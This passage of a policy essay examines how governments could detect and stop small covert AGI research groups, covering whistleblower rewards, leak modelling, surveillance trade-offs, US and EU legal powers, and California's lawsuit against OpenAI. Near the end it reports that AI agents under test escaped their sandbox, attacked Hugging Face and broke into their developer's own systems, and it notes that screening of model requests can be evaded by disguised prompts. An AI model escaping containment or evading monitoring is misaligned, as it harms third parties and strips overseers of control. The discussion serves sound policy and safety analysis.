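Inspectors can work on site at a declared developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests similar auditors for AI companies. An AI system could also screen a company's code, experiment logs and documents and report only apparent violations to the inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Scher rates automated review among the best methods for declared developers. But staff might trick the screening system, and inspectors would need a way to confirm that it had been given all the code.

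Developers might also have to register their research plans before starting work. This would mainly stop honest firms from breaking the law by accident. It would also make it hard for a dishonest firm that skipped registration to claim it had misunderstood a technical definition, which would otherwise be its best excuse. Another cheap measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. A twelve-person firm would need nearly half its staff to sign, and may not have five divisions.

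None of this affects a group of twenty people that never registered. The table shows what investigators would need before they could use each main method against such a group.

| Method | What investigators need first | Use against an unregistered group of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors, code review, registered plans, signed statements | A declared developer | None, unless a member still works for one |
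| Whistleblowers | Someone who knows and is willing to talk | Good, but few people know |
| Intelligence on known targets | A list of people or firms to watch | Good if a member is on the list |
| Intelligence on unknown targets | A pattern to search for | Poor, because small projects look ordinary |
| Interviews | A name | Fair, though people lie |
| Search warrants | Grounds to suspect a place or person | Good for confirming a suspicion |
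| Sting operations | A group that is still hiring or buying | Fair at the start, poor later |
| Review of training on monitored chips | A group that needs more chips than it owns | Good if it tries to scale up |

The last method is useful because a hidden group could test ideas on its own few chips but would be tempted to rent a large cluster for the main training run. If the owners of large clusters had to submit training code for review, inspectors could look for methods that nobody had published or registered. Scher considers this especially valuable, though it would not detect a group that stays small.

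The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for interviews and searches. It lets inspectors question staff and lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, though no state has ever demanded one. Undercover officers could also run stings by offering to sell chips to a suspected group or applying to join it. This might not work against twenty old friends who already own their servers, because they may not need to buy chips or recruit strangers.

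### Paying people to report

Scher expects whistleblowing and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Whistleblowing would also be one of the easiest to set up, because governments already run similar schemes. Scher's model is the whistleblower programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Anyone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties in the case exceed $1 million. Whistleblowers can remain anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

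The payments vary greatly from year to year, so somebody who is about to risk a career can't count on being paid. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards of just over $60 million to 48 people. A year earlier the agency had awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*, but about $98 million of that went to two of them. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency turned down all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026.

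The SEC also received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. An office that collected tips about AI research would need enough staff to sort through them, and many of the tips would probably concern firms that had done nothing illegal.

The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of what the government collects, which would work badly against a hidden AI project because a group with no revenue may have little to collect. In one 2025 case, the SEC credited a whistleblower with substantially advancing an investigation but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money. A legislature could instead promise a fixed sum from public funds. Even $10 million for each confirmed project would be small compared with the cost of tracking chips.

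A harder problem is that in a group of twenty, nearly everyone who knows enough to be a useful informant has committed the crime. The SEC reduced four awards in 2025 because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and eight more because they had waited too long to report. The US Justice Department has the same problem with price-fixing cartels, so it offers immunity to the first company that confesses, which gives each member a reason to confess before the others. The Sanders bill would allow sentences of up to 20 years, so a similar offer might persuade a member of a hidden group more than money would. The offer should exclude founders, who could otherwise start an illegal project in order to be paid for reporting it.

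Anonymity also protects informants less in a small group. An employee of a company with 5,000 staff can report a secret training run and remain one of several hundred suspects. If only four people knew about the run, the others will soon work out who talked. An investigator can help protect the informant by finding a second source for the same facts, such as an invoice, before confronting anyone.

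### Protection for AI workers in late 2026

If AGI research were a crime, California's general whistleblower law would protect employees who reported it, even at a firm far below any compute threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.

Such research is legal at present, so a worried employee needs a law that protects warnings about danger. SB 53 protects these warnings only when they come from staff at developers above its compute threshold whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also have the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Contractors have no protection because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly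 analysis. This is a serious omission because contractors often test models for dangerous behaviour.

An employer that retaliates faces a state fine of at most $10,000. The employee can also sue, and in some circumstances the employer must then prove it had a legitimate reason. That may deter a startup with investors, but a hidden group is unlikely to worry about an employment lawsuit, and some of its members may be unpaid volunteers whom employment law doesn't cover. Members who report the group would need immunity, secrecy and perhaps physical protection.

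No federal statute specifically protects AI workers who report dangers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has been before the U.S. Congress since May 2025. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest of the federal proposals because it would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, two senators offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections. None of these has become law. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

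Sayidali and colleagues also describe pressures that matter a great deal at startups, where much of an employee's pay may be in shares they can't sell without the company's cooperation. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Such agreements discourage employees from speaking out even when a court wouldn't enforce them, because employees may not know that. The SEC therefore treats imposing such an agreement as itself an offence. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to do the same for AI, and to state plainly that taking away someone's shares counts as retaliation.

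A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher at an outside safety group (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in the decision. The researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders. Twenty House Democrats asked the company to explain what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal.

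*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) points out that Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating an OpenAI security incident. Koch isn't neutral, because he runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises employees like Korbak. Whoever is right, other employees have learned that they may lose their jobs for talking privately with an outside safety group. Under a research ban, the law should name an official whom staff may always contact, regardless of the company's confidentiality rules.

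The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer send documents to the AI Office anonymously and answer its questions through a secure inbox. AIWI notes that contractors and suppliers can use it as well as employees. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act from retaliation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. That protection applies only to people who have a contract under EU law.

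The AI Act whistleblower channel has two limits for finding hidden research. The Act largely excludes models that nobody has put on the market, so a secret laboratory might not be violating it. The AI Office also has up to three months, or six in exceptional cases, to tell a whistleblower what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A group could finish a sizeable training run in that time.

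### How likely a small group is to leak

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate how long groups of different sizes could keep a secret. His model assumes that each person who knows has the same small chance of exposing it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident. When that chance is very small, his formula simplifies to:

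chance of exposure ≈ 1 − e^(−leak rate × number of people × years)

Grimes estimated the leak rate from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. For each secret, he chose the rate that would have given it an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest figure, about four leaks per million person-years, and the FBI case gave about 245.

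| | 20 people for five years | 10,000 people for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 100 | 50,000 |
| Chance of exposure at 4 leaks per million person-years | 0.04% | 18% |
| Chance of exposure at 245 leaks per million person-years | 2.4% | Nearly 100% |

These percentages are not very reliable. Grimes could only use secrets that somebody had exposed, which makes leaks look more common than they are. He also assumed that about 30,000 people could have exposed PRISM, although far fewer probably knew about it, so his rate per person is probably too low. No one knows which error is larger, and the 60-fold gap between his own cases shows how much depends on the kind of secret.

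A smaller group will still leak less than a larger one if their members are equally likely to talk. A founder choosing twenty people can also pick close friends or fellow believers, which is impossible when hiring thousands. But everyone in a small group may know enough to give investigators the whole story, whereas most people in a large project see only part of it. A small group may also need more years, and each year adds to the risk of a leak.

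Under the model, a reward scheme would have to raise the leak rate to about seven per thousand person-years to have an even chance of exposing a group of twenty within five years. That is some 1,700 times Grimes's lowest rate and 28 times his highest. An offer of immunity and several million dollars might produce that many leaks, since none of his three cases involved such an offer, but a legislature shouldn't assume that it would.

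### Hiring, money, publications and customers

Recruiters, landlords, suppliers, spouses and former colleagues also see parts of a project and might notice something unusual. They often have less reason than insiders to keep quiet.

Hiring is most visible when a project recruits well-known people. If six specialists in the same area resign from different companies within a month and none announces a new job, their former colleagues will talk about it. But researchers often leave to start companies, and many of those companies disclose little at first. A group of less prominent people would attract even less notice.

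In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A similar silence would be a weaker clue in AI, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a researcher who stops publishing may just have taken a job at one of them. Investigators would do better to watch what people do publish. Scher points out that some violators might post forbidden results for ideological reasons, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

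Raising money from outside investors creates records. An American company that raises money privately often has to file a short notice with the SEC naming its directors and executives and the amount raised. Investors also ask for accounts and talk to one another. The Sanders bill would make funding a banned system illegal, which would give investors a strong reason to ask what a laboratory was doing. A small project could avoid leaving these records if a few wealthy members paid for it themselves.

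Banks see payments for chips, electricity and salaries, and they must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury. However, a $500,000 payment for two servers looks like an ordinary business purchase. It would stand out only if the buyer's stated business had no use for such equipment, or if someone compared the payment with a register of chips. The Treasury also made small companies harder to investigate in March 2025, when it exempted American companies from a new duty to report their real owners.

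A product is the hardest thing to hide because customers have to hear about it. If an unknown firm began selling a model much better than its declared resources could explain, an official could buy access and test it. Scher proposes such evaluations to detect unexplained gains in capability, but warns that they would only justify a closer look, because researchers can't accurately predict how much a given amount of computing or a new method should improve a model. This check would miss a group that kept its model private.

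### How many people investigators would have to watch

The case for watching people rather than machines depends partly on there being few people to watch. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, but the count could range from thousands, if it includes only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. An intelligence agency could keep track of thousands of people, but nobody could closely watch tens of millions.

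Tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people could advance the frontier today, but it is probably too low for the number who could break the ban. A competent engineer who could never have invented the leading methods may be able to use them once they are published, and universities train more such people every year. The list would also go out of date quickly.

Screening even a short list of people produces many false alarms. Suppose investigators screened 30,000 researchers, 20 of whom belonged to a hidden group, with a test that caught 80% of members and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else. It would flag 16 members and about 1,500 other people. Scher suggests research into better lie detectors for interviews, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could help investigators decide where to look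 next. It could help when they already suspect someone, but it is a poor way to choose suspects from a whole profession.

AI systems that do research weaken the estimate further. Scher argues that once they can do most of the work, a secret project will no longer need experts, only chips. Five people directing many copies of a capable AI system might do the work of twenty, and in Grimes's model the smaller staff alone would cut the number of leaks by three quarters.

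Investigators would also benefit, because monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. If the group used a model on a company's servers, the company could screen its requests for forbidden research, as many companies already do for other banned uses. But users might disguise their requests, and the screening wouldn't cover a model running on the group's own chips. Scher therefore also proposes limiting the spread of models that can do AI research, or preventing their development. One suggestion is to cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data. A cap might restrict future models, but it wouldn't affect openly published models that already write code well.

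### The laboratory in Reedley

No one has publicly reported the discovery of an illegal AGI project, so evidence about small hidden laboratories has to come from other fields. One such laboratory operated in Reedley, California. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a city code enforcement officer, saw a garden hose coming through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people in lab coats, freezers, chemicals and about a thousand mice. Labels on some containers named dangerous infections, including HIV and malaria.

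The company behind the laboratory sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. It had previously operated in Fresno, about 25 miles away, where firefighters put out a fire at its premises in 2020. Officials in different agencies had therefore come across the business before, but none had recognised it as an unlicensed laboratory holding material labelled as disease samples.

Harper understood that something was wrong on her first visit, but a full response took months. State and county officials inspected the building with warrants in March 2023. According to a 2023 report by the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, local officials struggled to get help from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose staff hung up on them several times. The committee also reported that the FBI closed its inquiry after deciding the site held no weapons of mass destruction. The CDC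 sent a team in May, after the local congressman intervened. The team identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels but did not test the samples.

The delay was partly because federal rules focus on laboratories that receive government money or handle a listed set of especially dangerous organisms. A privately funded laboratory outside those categories may not have to tell any federal agency that it exists. The law leaves a similar gap for small AI developers, which fall below its thresholds. In October 2023, prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with selling improperly labelled medical tests and lying to officials, because his products gave them an easier case than his laboratory did.

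### Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with thousands of followers, made the nerve agent sarin in a purpose-built plant near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 its members released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police at first suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims.

Within two weeks, people living near the plant complained of a foul smell, and nearby vegetation died. Police traced purchases of chemicals used to make sarin to companies connected with the group. By November, a police laboratory had also found residues that sarin leaves when it breaks down in soil taken from near the site. The national newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the finding on January 1, 1995. Aum's leaders responded by hiding the plant's purpose behind a fake shrine. On March 20, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway,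 killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The police had planned a large raid for two days later, and the group had learned of it.

By the end of 1994 the authorities had complaints from neighbours, purchase records and physical evidence, but several things held them back. The evidence was split among local police forces. Officers were also wary of investigating a registered religion because the state had persecuted religious groups before 1945. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until after the subway attack. The Tokyo police got a clear reason to act in February 1995, when members kidnapped a man in the city.

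The police even had an inside source. In 1989 members of Aum murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son. A few months later one of the killers anonymously sent the police a map showing where the child was buried. Officers searched the area, found nothing and did not solve the murders until 1995. A reward might have produced more information, but the police would still have needed to search thoroughly.

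The Reedley and Aum cases suggest that an authority should take reports from neighbours and junior officials seriously and pass them quickly to someone who understands them. An AI project would probably be harder to notice, because a room with two servers has a high electricity bill and some fan noise, while a chemical plant smells and a laboratory full of mice needs feeding and cleaning. We also know about both cases only because somebody eventually noticed, so they can't show how many other laboratories escaped attention.

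### Objections to monitoring researchers

Almost everyone on a list of high-risk researchers would be innocent. To find the few who weren't, a government might read their messages, examine their bank records and question their friends. It would be watching them because of what they know, before anyone had evidence of a crime. Researchers might avoid lawful subjects that attracted attention, including some kinds of safety research. A government could also use the files it collected against its critics. Scher concedes that officials could misuse these methods for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to extend surveillance too far, and that even well-meaning officials could do harm by applying the rules badly.

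The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. A judge acquitted one professor, Anming Hu, and prosecutors dropped charges against another, Gang Chen. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Many leading AI researchers were born in China, so a badly run search for hidden projects could easily lead to similar prosecutions and fears.

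Scher suggests safeguards. Software could screen code and messages, passing only likely violations to a human reviewer. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and a researcher's own government could oversee interviews.

These safeguards suit declared developers best. An AI company's employees would know that inspectors were checking their work computers, and they could keep private matters elsewhere or change jobs. But a search for unknown groups would have to cover people's private phones and accounts, and even automated screening would involve reading everyone's messages. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 people, officials would examine the private lives of 300 innocent researchers.

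Whistleblower channels avoid most of this because they involve no general surveillance. Scher considers them minimally invasive and hard to misuse, although malicious tips can still hurt innocent people. A government could therefore start with rewards, immunity and a well-staffed tip line, and allow surveillance only of people against whom it had specific evidence. Some groups of twenty would probably escape detection, and legislators would have to decide whether catching them justified watching tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

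## Legal powers to inspect, search and stop a private firm

An authority that receives a credible tip about a private firm can start asking questions at once. In the United States, it needs evidence before it can enter the building, and it needs a law it can enforce before it can stop the work. Officials could use most of the powers described here against AGI research only if Congress or a state banned it.

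### From a tip to a court order

If a ban is in force and a former contractor reports the twelve-person firm for running prohibited experiments, an official can start by calling the firm. The firm may decline to answer questions, but lying to a federal investigator is a crime.

The next step is usually a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate because it suspects a violation, or only because it wants to be sure there isn't one. The demand must be within the agency's authority and reasonably specific, and the material must be relevant. If a firm refuses, the agency has to go to court to enforce the subpoena, which can take weeks or months.

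Companies can't refuse to hand over records on the ground that the records would incriminate them. The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, and in 1974 the Supreme Court denied it to a partner in a three-man law firm who tried to withhold the firm's records. Twenty friends who never formed a company might have a better claim, because each could argue that handing over files amounts to admitting that the files exist and who controls them. Courts disagree about whether a suspect has to reveal the password to an encrypted drive.

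Investigators may learn more from the firm's suppliers. They can subpoena a cloud company for a customer's name, payment details and dates of use. They generally need a search warrant to read the code and weights the customer stored there, but they can order the provider to preserve those files for 90 days while they apply for one.

A judge will issue a search warrant if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. The contractor's statement might be enough, especially if invoices for 64 chips supported it. An anonymous tip usually needs some confirmation. Once agents have a warrant, they can take the firm's servers and drives as evidence.

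The rules are stricter when the servers are in somebody's house. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at an Oregon home to look for heat from marijuana grow lamps. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and presumptively needed a warrant. Investigators can usually get the electricity bill with a subpoena, though a bill for two servers would prove little.

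Seizing the servers may stop the work, but a firm can rent more. To forbid the firm to continue, the government needs an injunction, a court order the firm must obey. A federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the firm if waiting would cause irreparable harm. This order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. For a longer order before trial, the government must show that it will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, and that the order is fair and in the public interest. A cloud company that knows of the injunction and helps the firm break it can also be held in contempt.

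### The powers of the EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office usually starts with a developer's documents. If they don't show whether the developer has complied with the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model that may pose systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

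| Power | American officials enforcing a ban | EU AI Office today |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Subpoena, for which suspicion is enough | Written request that gives its legal basis and purpose |
| Test the model | Consent, a court order, or a copy seized under a warrant | Commission decision |
| Enter the premises | Consent, a warrant or a special inspection law | No such power in the rules on general-purpose models |
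| Stop a release | Court order | Commission decision to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Stop a training run | Court order | No express power |
| Take servers | Warrant | None |

The AI Office can act against a product more easily than American officials can, because the Commission makes the decision and the developer has to challenge it in court afterwards. It would struggle against a firm that hid its research, because the Act does not let it search the developers of general-purpose models the way the Commission's competition officials can search companies, by arriving unannounced, going through offices and sealing rooms. Investigating a secret laboratory in Munich would fall to the German police, who would need to suspect a crime under German law.

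### Inspections without a warrant

Inspectors would find it easier to check AI firms if they could walk in without a judge's permission. American law allows this for a few closely regulated businesses. In New York v. Burger (1987), police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked to see his licence and his record of the vehicles there. He had neither. The officers searched the yard and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections:

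1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without warrants must be necessary to serve that interest.
3. The law must tell owners to expect inspections and limit their time, place and scope, so that it does the job of a warrant.

The Court read the exception for closely regulated industries narrowly in Los Angeles v. Patel (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. It also said that nothing about hotels posed a clear and significant risk to the public.

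AI developers would probably fare worse than hotels on that last point, particularly after the break-ins of 2026. But they have no long history of close regulation, and many would say that they just write software. The government could cite Donovan v. Dewey (1981), a mining case in which the Court remarked that it would be absurd to exempt a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power from such inspections merely because its regulation was recent. No court has decided whether AI development belongs on the list. A licensing law for large clusters would have a fair chance of surviving, though a law that let officials enter any office with a computer would almost certainly fail.

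If the government couldn't inspect AI developers without a warrant, it wouldn't lose much, because it could use administrative warrants instead. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor turned away a workplace safety inspector. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant but could get one without evidence against the firm if the agency showed it had chosen the firm under a neutral plan. A regulator could therefore pick names at random from a register of AI developers and ask a judge for warrants to inspect them. This works only for registered firms, so officials would still need probable cause to search an unregistered group's house for evidence of a crime.

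### Whether research counts as speech

The First Amendment protects speech, and scientists would argue that it also protects their experiments. The closest cases are two disputes about encryption software. In one, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but American export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999, a federal appeals court in California held, by two votes to one, that source code is expression and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it happens. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, which means the opinion is influential but not binding. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

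Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said that code also performs tasks, and that the government can regulate that function more freely. A year later, an appeals court in New York used similar reasoning to uphold an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

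These cases help someone who wants to publish code more than someone who wants to run it, because training a model is closer to carrying out a chemical reaction than to printing the recipe. Model weights are harder to classify. People share them to spread knowledge, but nobody can read several hundred billion numbers and learn what the author was thinking, so the reasoning in Junger fits them poorly. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech.

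The government would defend a ban by arguing that the ban regulates conduct. American law already forbids private laboratories to keep certain deadly pathogens without registering, although anyone may write about them. A limit on training compute fits this argument well because it applies to every large run, whatever the developer hopes to learn.

Developers have a better case against a rule that bans certain kinds of research. Such a rule singles out experiments by the knowledge they might produce, and in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) the Supreme Court described both creating and sharing information as speech. If judges applied that to research, the government would have to show that the law served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. Preventing human extinction is surely a compelling interest, but the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was real and that a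 small firm's experiments added to it, and experts disagree about both.

Companies have already brought such challenges to much milder laws. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the company argued that the law compelled it to speak and destroyed its trade secrets. Any company with investors would have reason to bring a similar suit against a ban on its main activity, and a court could suspend the ban while it considered the case.

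### The hydrogen bomb article and "born secret" ideas

Nuclear secrecy is the nearest American precedent for restricting ideas that private people develop themselves. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the 1954 act that replaced it kept. The category covers all information on the design of atomic weapons and the production of special nuclear material unless the government has declassified it. It applies no matter who had the idea, so a privately developed weapon design is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, and lawyers call such information "born secret". Under the 1954 act, the government can ask a court to stop people from disclosing it.

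In United States v. Progressive (1979), the government went to court to stop The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had roughly worked this out from interviews, unclassified publications and visits to weapons plants. In March, a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to print his article. Warren accepted that a mistaken order would seriously harm free speech but thought that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

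The order lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. Its author was Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive printed the article that November. No appeals court ruled on whether the order, or the rule behind it, was constitutional.

Supporters of a research ban can point out that a judge stopped a private publisher, relying on a statute and expert evidence of extreme danger. However, that case concerned a narrow subject that the government had kept secret for decades. Much AI research is already public, and medicine and advertising use the same methods. The case also suggests that an order against one publisher achieves little when other people can work out the same information.

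The rule more directly affected KMS Industries, a small company in Michigan. Around 1970, it began developing nuclear fusion with lasers, using ideas from its own staff. The Atomic Energy Commission regarded some of the work as Restricted Data, but eventually let KMS continue at its own expense under government security rules. This is a useful model for a licensed AI firm, but not for a group in hiding, because KMS operated openly and wanted official permission.

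A developer could also challenge a ban as too vague. The Constitution requires a criminal law to tell ordinary people what it forbids and to keep the police from enforcing it arbitrarily. Judges accept more vagueness in business regulations, in laws that punish only people who know what they are doing, and in rules that let firms ask for a ruling in advance. They are stricter when a law affects speech. A list of prohibited experiments, backed by an office that answered questions quickly, would probably survive a challenge. The Sanders bill's ban on systems that could "greatly accelerate" AI research would be easier to challenge, because a developer may not know what a system can do until after building it.

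### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI tests what a state can do without a research ban. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state opened a formal investigation and, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco on November 16.

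The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment with too little oversight, and missed or ignored signs of their escape for weeks before the attack. It also alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, even the Attorney General of the most populous US state could not quickly get full records from a company whose address, officers and lawyers he knew.

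Bonta relies on two old and very general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says OpenAI's promises about safety were misleading and its testing unfair. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with a whole community's rights, such as polluting a river. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens everyone with a computer connected to the internet. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes Bonta's simpler version: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

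The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end these practices and fix the nuisance. It also asks for civil penalties, repayment of money that OpenAI gained unfairly, and the surrender of profits. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on LessWrong, calls the injunction somewhat underspecified about what OpenAI would have to change. Vinyas also notes that other states' suits seek remedies ranging from incident reports to a halt on new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

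OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The published reports partly answer the claim of secrecy, but the reply is a weak defence to the claim of unsafe testing, because a danger is no less serious when the whole industry shares it.

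The case does not include a claim under SB 53, probably because the break-in didn't breach it. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and Vinyas's list of the claims also omits SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or under evaluation.

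The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on Bonta's newsletter about the complaint a week after it was filed, and no ruling had been reported by then. Garrett Baker, a reader of Vinyas's summary, doubted that the suit would move fast enough to matter unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction. An injunction would be easier to get under California law than in federal court. If the government shows that it will probably win under a statute that authorises injunctions, such as the Unfair Competition Law, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

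Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law on November 12. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Such an order would in effect be the research ban that legislators have not passed. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property. If the nonprofits could show this, activists could use the law against small laboratories that the state had no time to pursue.

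### If the developer had been small

Both of Bonta's legal theories would work against a small company. The Unfair Competition Law sets no minimum for revenue or computing power, and the *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* stresses that legislators deliberately wrote it broadly. The law does require a business practice, so an unpaid group with no customers might escape it, but nuisance law applies to anyone.

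Finding out about the incident would have been harder. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face had the staff and skill to notice an intrusion and the standing to complain about it. OpenAI then announced the incident itself, to a press that follows the company closely.

A twelve-person firm might have had the same accident with less publicity. If its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face would still have seen the intrusion and could have called the FBI, which could have traced the rented servers to a customer. If the agents had attacked a small business with no security staff, perhaps nobody would have noticed. If they had only broken into the firm's own systems, as some of OpenAI's agents did, only the firm would have known. SB 53 would not have required a report, and the founders would have had good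 commercial reasons to keep quiet.

Even a famous company can keep many loss-of-control incidents hidden. According to state figures reported by Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public. The state learned of the other 50 or more because it was already asking about one of them, and it would have had no reason to question a firm it had never heard of.

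A short training run could also end before a case began. The state sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the break-in, almost four times as long as the twelve-person firm's 30-day tuning run. Bonta had to build his case from general laws and whatever documents the company sent him. A regulator with a clear statute and an inspector on site could move much faster.

### Moving the work abroad

A firm that expects an injunction might move to a country that allows its research. American law can still reach it in several ways, but none works reliably against people willing to stay abroad.

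Export controls would be the first obstacle. They cover technical knowledge as well as goods, and under the "deemed export" rule a company may need a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign employee in California. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added to its list of controlled items the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A new rule could cover less powerful models, but export controls generally don't cover published information or what a researcher already knows.

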